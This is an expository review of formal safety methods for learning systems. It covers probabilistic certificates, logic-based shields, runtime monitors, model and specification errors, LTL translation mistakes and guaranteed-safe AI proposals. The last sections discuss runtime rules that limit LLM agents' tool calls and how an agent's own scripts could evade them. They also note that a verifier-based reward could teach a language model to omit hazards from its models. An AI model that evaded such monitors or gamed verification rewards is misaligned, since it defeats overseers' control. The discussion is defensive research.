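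Curcio and colleagues write that the Humanoid policy guarantees that the robot never falls, but their test shows only, with 99 per cent confidence, that the risk of a fall is at most 1 per cent. The bound holds only for runs of limited length, with starting states and disturbances drawn as in the simulator. Lowering the bound to one in a million at the same confidence would take about 4.6 million successful runs. A certificate could establish a risk that low just by using a higher threshold, provided someone can find a certificate that passes the check.

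The tests and the evolutionary algorithm need a lot of simulation. Training the Humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 hours on a single core. Standard learning algorithms took between 5 and 20 hours with one graphics card but gave no guarantee.

### Filters from hybrid-systems proofs

A symbolic proof also avoids dividing the state space, because it treats position and speed as variables in formulas. Feng and colleagues use differential dynamic logic, a logic for hybrid systems, which combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. The statement to prove for the train has the form

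Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

It means that if the initial condition holds, the train is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller makes a decision and the train then moves for up to T seconds. In the simplest version, the controller may always brake at rate B, but may accelerate at rate A only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The left side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for the full T seconds and then braked. With the numbers used earlier, the train may accelerate only if it is at least 71 metres from e.

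The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and still holds after every round. Here the invariant is h ≥ 0, the same condition as for the barrier function. Braking leaves h unchanged, and the controller accelerates only if h ≥ 0 will still hold afterwards. A person can carry out this proof with the proof assistant KeYmaera X. The proof holds for all positive values of A, B and T, and a program can turn the controller's rule into a filter for any learner.

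A fixed filter must assume the weakest brakes the train might have. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues relax this assumption as measurements come in. In one version, a command u produces an acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The filter keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and assumes that full braking produces a deceleration of only the lower bound times B minus the upper bound. If the bounds are 0.7 and 0.1, the filter assumes a braking rate of 0.6 and allows 83 metres for the train to stop from 10 metres per second. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.02, it allows only 54 metres.

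The measurements contain random noise, so the bounds and the resulting safety guarantee hold only with a certain probability. For every rule that computes a bound from measurements, the framework generates a formula that the designer must prove. The designer must also prove that any state the filter classifies as safe remains safe when the bounds improve. The agent can learn when to update its bounds, and so how to use its permitted probability of error.

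The unknown quantity can also vary along the track. If the effect of the slope on acceleration changes by at most k per metre, a measurement at one point gives a bound on the effect nearby. With k = 0.001, a measured effect of 0.1 means the effect 50 metres away is at most 0.15, plus an allowance for noise.

In this approach an expert, rather than the computer, has to choose the form of the model, find the invariant and complete the proofs. Feng and colleagues describe the required human insight as "minimal yet crucial" and demonstrate the framework on four case studies. Finding a model and an invariant would be much harder for a walking robot that keeps making and losing contact with the ground than for a train on a track, whose physics is simple enough to write down.

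### Detecting a certificate that no longer holds

All these guarantees depend on known or bounded dynamics, and small modelling errors can invalidate them. If the drone near the wall drifts towards it with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, the expected factor for V rises from 1 to 1.08 and the certificate no longer holds. The true risk is then 100 per cent instead of 0.77 per cent, because a random walk with no net drift away from the wall eventually reaches it.

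*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that looks for such errors while the system runs. A single rise in V does not show that the certificate is invalid, because V only has to avoid rising on average. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets at each step that V will change by more than the certificate allows on average. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 100. If the certificate is valid, the bets are fair or unfavourable, as they were for the gambler described earlier. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 per cent, however long the system runs.

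In their example, a robot at each step either moves 1 centimetre towards its target or, with probability 0.25, slips back by the same distance. If the monitor bets its whole wealth, a forward step multiplies the wealth by 0.75 and a slip multiplies it by 1.75. The expected factor is 1 under the assumed slip probability. If the robot instead slips half the time, the wealth typically grows by about 15 per cent per step and passes 100 after roughly 34 steps.

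An error that occurs in only one place, such as a steep stretch of the route, is harder to detect because the monitor loses money everywhere else. Giacobbe and colleagues found that the monitor detects such errors better if it bases its stakes on recent observations and observations from nearby states. It still has to observe the error for some time before it can raise an alarm, and the system may have an accident first.

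## When the model or the specification is wrong

The guarantees described so far rest on three premises: the model allows everything that the real system can do, the controller observes the state correctly, and the labels and the formula express what the designer meant. Because a proof assumes these premises, a program that checks every line of it will not detect whether one of them is false.

### A case missing from the model

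One omission can disable a shield, as Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, show with a pump that keeps a mine dry. The controller must satisfy two formulas:

G (highwater → X pump)

G (methane → X ¬pump)

The pump must run after high water, or the mine may flood. It must be off after methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. A shield exists under the model's assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do occur together, every action violates one of the two formulas, so the shield has no permissible action.

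Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine that met the assumption and tested them in one that did not. One fixed shield allowed whatever action the agent chose when no action was legal. Its success rate was 100 per cent in training and 0 in the test. The task was still possible in the test, where the pump had to run after high water only if there was no methane. Two constrained learning algorithms without shields, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, so the problem is not limited to shields.

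A model doesn't have to list exactly what can happen in a real mine, because it may allow more than that. If the designer leaves out the assumption about methane, synthesis fails because no controller can switch a pump on and off at the same time, so the designer learns of the conflict before the pump goes into service. But Carr and colleagues point out that if the model lacks some of the real transitions, it is generally impossible to build a shield with the same hard guarantee.

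A model in which any pipe may burst at any moment covers more of what could happen, but the shield may then forbid almost every action. In practice, designers leave out events they consider too unlikely, so the guarantee depends on that judgement.

### Noticing the error during operation

A program can compare the model with what actually happens. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes ModelPlex, an algorithm in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that derives two kinds of monitor from a proven model. A controller monitor tests whether an action obeys the control rule in the proof. A model monitor takes the states before and after a step and returns "true" only if the model allows that change. According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method for shielding a learner uses both.

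A model monitor can detect that the model is wrong from a single transition that the model rules out. The betting monitor for certificates, described in the previous section, is slower because it needs many observations to show that a probability is wrong.

Even so, the alarm may come too late. For example, wet rails might reduce the maximum braking of the train that must stop before a point on the track from the modelled 1 m/s² to 0.7 m/s². The train is travelling at 10 m/s when it brakes fully, 60 metres from the point. After one second, the model predicts a speed of 9 m/s but the speedometer shows 9.3 m/s, so the monitor raises the alarm. By then, nobody can prevent the train from passing the point at 4 m/s, because it needs 71 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the driver had tested the brakes a kilometre earlier, the alarm would have come in time.

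Many designs switch to a fallback controller after an alarm. Georgescu and colleagues trace shielding back to this idea, the "simplex architecture", in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one. A fallback only helps if its safety does not depend on the assumption that has just failed. The train's fallback is full braking, so it does not help when wet rails cause the braking to fail.

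Another response is to change the model and carry on. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* proposes to alter the equations of motion, the control program and the safety proof together, so that the requirement stays the same. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) mentions the looser option of continuing to use information from the proof outside the part of the world that the model covers.

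The shield of Brorholt and colleagues estimates transition probabilities during training. In most of their environments, it led to about as many violations as a shield that uses the true model. However, it takes the graph of possible transitions as given, so it can correct wrong probabilities but cannot add missing transitions.

Georgescu and colleagues let a program repair the specification itself:

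1. A checker watches for violations of the assumptions and pauses the agent when it finds one.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
3. A synthesis tool tests whether a controller exists under the weaker assumptions. If so, it builds a new shield.
4. If not, the tool returns a strategy by which the environment wins, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees too.

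In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. Agents with this shield succeeded in every run, in both training and the test. They also collected more reward in the test than a fixed controller synthesised from the repaired rules (−765 against −1,018), because they could learn which permitted actions earned the most. In the Atari game Seaquest, the researchers made the submarine's oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. The fixed shield failed because it was built for the old rate. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped only the diving targets that had become unreachable.

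The accompanying theorem shows that the new specification has a controller, fits the observed run, and is no stricter than the old one. A repair that allowed the pump to run despite methane whenever the water was high would also meet these conditions. The mine's operators should decide whether to risk a flood or an explosion, but the program selects a repair without their input. They can at least read the result afterwards, because it is a short formula.

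The synthesis tool can also expose unstated assumptions. When Georgescu and colleagues added the requirement that high water must always clear eventually, the tool found no controller, because methane might never go away. They had to assume that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row, again and again.

### When the controller misreads the state

A shield looks up the allowed actions for the current state, so that state must be identified correctly. In Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the user supplies a function that translates observations into model states, and synthesis does not check this function. If the hot-water tank holds 3.6 litres and the function rounds this to 4, the shield lets the valve close, and three seconds later the level may be 0.6 litres, below the permitted minimum of 1.

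When sensors don't show the full state, the shields of Carr and colleagues allow an action only if the agent can still stay safe afterward, no matter which of the states consistent with its history it is in. These shields don't use probabilities.

The shield of Carr and colleagues fails if a sensor can confuse almost any state with any other. TaxiNet is a benchmark in which a neural network estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. The model has 16 states, and the network's errors come from real data. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) found that the shield has an empty winning region on TaxiNet. The shield treats a state with a probability of one in ten thousand the same as one with a probability of 49 per cent, and no action is safe in all the possible states.

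Two alternatives use the error rates. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) make the perception network output a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state of the set. If no action qualifies, they suggest handing control back to a human. The probability holds only if the images seen in operation resemble those used for calibration, and it may no longer hold if a new policy steers the aircraft to other parts of the taxiway.

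Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate how often each true state leads to each reading, with a confidence interval for every rate. The estimates do not depend on how often the aircraft visits a state. During the run, the shield keeps a range for the probability of each state and updates it by Bayes' rule, always assuming the least favourable rates. In their example with two states, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A new reading has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible updated probability of state 1 is

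(0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the designer demands a probability of at least 0.6, the shield blocks it.

The table shows the outcomes of 200 simulated 20-step runs on TaxiNet, using the threshold that gave each shield its lowest failure rate. The aircraft's motion was known exactly.

| What the shield uses | Reached an unsafe state | Stuck | Finished safely |
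|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All readings, estimated error rates taken as exact | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All readings, a sample of the possible error rates | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| All readings, worst case over the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

With 200 runs, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even the most careful method failed in a quarter of the runs, despite having a perfect model of the dynamics. Getting stuck may be acceptable for an aircraft on a taxiway, which can stop and wait for a pilot, but not for one in the air.

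The theorem behind the worst-case shield gives only a weak guarantee here. If every allowed action is safe with probability at least β, a run of H steps is safe with probability at least βᴴ, which is 36 per cent for β = 0.95 and 20 steps. The method was also too slow to be practical with 82 or 344 states, though it was practical with 16 and 50.

Better measurements seem more promising than better methods of inferring the state from poor ones. In a cart-and-pole task where each reading almost identified the state, 97 to 99 per cent of runs finished safely with every shield. In another benchmark, a grid world with limited fuel, the agent could originally observe directly whether it had crashed or run out of fuel. An ordinary trained controller solved that version almost perfectly, and Scarbro and Mangal had to hide these signals before shields could make a difference. A designer who can add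 a reliable fuel gauge should do so before building a shield that guesses the fuel level. The gauge also needs testing in the conditions in which the system will run, just as a camera's error rates measured on sunny days may not hold at night.

### Formulas that mean something else

A specification can be wrong even if the model and the sensors are perfect. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked language models to translate a requirement that operators may override an automatic mode manually, except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. One model wrote

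G ((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override_permitted)

The model's formula only specifies when the system must permit an override. During EMCON the left side of the implication is false, so a system can permit overrides, violating the requirement, and still satisfy the formula. The formula also needs the condition G ((emcon ∨ hero) → X ¬override_permitted). Without it, even a correctly working shield built from the formula would never enforce the exception.

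People make such mistakes too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) began after a research talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues then tested two groups of students who had taken lectures on LTL, and 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods.

| Group | Wrong when translating English into LTL | Wrong when translating LTL into English |
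|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students (2022) | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake participants made when writing formulas was leaving out a G. A robot that crashes at its second step satisfies ¬crash, because without the G the formula concerns only the first step. When reading formulas, half of the first group of students and nine of the eleven in the second wrongly thought that φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") could be true even if ψ never happened. Someone who believes this would think that ¬customer U parcel allows the delivery robot never to collect the parcel.

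These rates probably overstate how often experts get simple formulas wrong. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had caused many errors in an earlier round, and some of the wrong answers were reasonable readings of ambiguous English. But the questions were short, whereas real specifications can contain dozens of interacting rules.

Newcomb and Ochoa had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents into formulas, with five attempts at each. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the formulas were correct, depending on the model, though the models date from 2025 and stronger ones have appeared since. The requirements that looked hardest were not always the ones the models got wrong. All models translated a long rule about repeated connection attempts correctly every time. They succeeded in only 27 per cent of attempts with the rule that whoever starts a call may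 talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

Smaller models need more help with translation. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines a language model with a search for similar examples and a grammar that rules out malformed formulas. For Mistral-7B, a model small enough to run locally, this raised the share of correct translations from 7 to 40 per cent. In one version of the system, 93 per cent of the formulas were well-formed but only 39 per cent were correct. A program can check the grammar from the formula alone, but checking the meaning also requires information about what the user wanted.

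The best reply to this objection is that a formula is much easier to examine than a neural network or a reward with hand-tuned numbers. Greenman and colleagues found far fewer errors when participants only had to judge whether a given run satisfied a formula. A tool can therefore generate a few runs, including unusual ones, for the designer to accept or reject. A run with an override during EMCON would have revealed the error. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a program that draws formulas as timelines, for much the same reason. Such checks only find errors in the cases that somebody looks at, so they do not reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

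### Learning the specification from examples

If people find it easier to judge runs than to write formulas, a program could work out the formula from the runs. Given examples of good and often bad behaviour, it searches for a formula that separates them. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) reviews one approach that looks for the formula that agrees with as many examples as possible, since some labels may be wrong. The paper itself addresses cases in which the record of what happened is also uncertain, for instance because a sensor may have missed an event.

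More than one formula will usually fit. Suppose the delivery robot has one good run (hall, parcel room, hall, customer) and one bad run (hall, customer, and then the hall for good). Each of these formulas is true of the good run and false of the bad one:

- ¬customer U parcel: the robot must not reach the customer before it has the parcel.
- F parcel: the robot must collect the parcel at some point.
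- X parcel: the robot must be in the parcel room at the second step.

A third run, in which the robot visits the customer before collecting the parcel, would distinguish between the first two formulas. If the designer marks this run as bad, the program can discard F parcel. Further questions can narrow the choice, as long as the program generates the right runs to ask about.

Rare dangers are the hardest to learn from demonstrations, because careful demonstrators avoid the situations from which the program could learn what to forbid. If no demonstration shows a crash, the examples are equally consistent with a ban on crashes and with no rule about them. Inference is therefore more useful for the order and timing of a task than for its prohibitions, which a designer should still write by hand.

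### Can the approach extend to general AI agents?

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems that act in the world at large. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. They consider the main alternatives inadequate for highly autonomous systems. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents.

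*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a related research agenda. Delgrange writes that current methods either do not scale or assume fully known dynamics or an accurate model of whatever matters to safety, and that these assumptions fail in open-ended settings. He wants agents to learn a world model that a verifier can analyse and that includes an estimate of its own reliability. When an agent meets a new situation, a language model would propose a specification and write a program that models the situation. A model checker would test the program and return counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise it. The agent would then act on the result and collect more data. A successful check could also serve as a reward for training the language model.

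Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery agent that has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the agent has never seen one there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the route as uncertified. This requires a sound estimate of the model's error where there is almost no data, and he notes that current estimators assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. Avoiding every uncertified route would keep the agent safe in the warehouse, but in an open world it might leave the agent with no route to take.

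The proposed reward for successful checks may also teach a language model to leave hazards out of the models it writes, if training rewards nothing else. For example, a model of the shortcut passes the check more easily if it omits the forklifts. Comparing the models with real events can correct such omissions, but for rare and serious accidents, the correction comes only after the harm has occurred.

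Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough for strong guarantees. Supporters can answer that a model only has to be cautious, not complete. A power grid operator doesn't need to simulate every electron to prove that a line will not overload. This answer works well for power grids, but a cautious model for an assistant that advises millions of people would have to allow for almost anything they might do with the advice.

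The specification is at least as hard to get right as the model. To use the formula G ¬harm, somebody must define a label *harm* that a program can evaluate in every state. Manganaris and colleagues, writing about robots, call the aim that systems behave "as desired" "fraught with ambiguity", even though collisions and forbidden rooms are easy to describe. An explanation of a chemical reaction is harder to label, because whether it causes harm may depend on what a reader does with it months later. People also disagree about many cases even when they have all the facts.

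A third objection, that formal proofs take experts too long for most projects, has become weaker now that AI systems produce machine-checked proofs of major results. These systems may well find the invariants and certificates that human experts have had to supply for trains and robots. But a safety proof, unlike the proof of a mathematical theorem, depends on a model of a physical system, and that model can be wrong. Faster proofs make it practical to verify larger models, but they don't show that the models are accurate.

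### Rules for what an agent may do

For agents built on language models, a more modest use of temporal logic avoids most of these problems. Such an agent acts by calling tools: it opens files, runs programs, sends messages. A rule can refer to these calls instead of their effects in the world:

G (read_secret → G ¬send_external)

Once the agent has read a secret file, it may never send anything outside the company. A program between the agent and its tools tracks this rule with a small automaton and refuses calls that would break it. The program needs no world model, because the forbidden event is a call that it can always refuse. The tank's shield had to plan ahead only because a closed valve could not reopen for three seconds. Perception is also simple, because the program receives each call exactly as the agent makes it.

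*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing run-time rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In the paper's tests on agents that run code, the rules prevented unsafe executions in more than 90 per cent of cases.

The main weakness is the labels, which may not cover every way of sending information. If the agent can write and run its own scripts, a script may upload the secret without any call labeled *send_external*. The designer can treat every script as a possible message and block them all once the agent has read the file. Like a cautious abstraction, this prevents the leak but also rules out harmless actions, and an agent that can no longer run code may be unable to finish its work. The rule also restricts only where information goes, so an agent that has never opened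 the secret file can still send a customer dangerously wrong instructions without breaking the rule.
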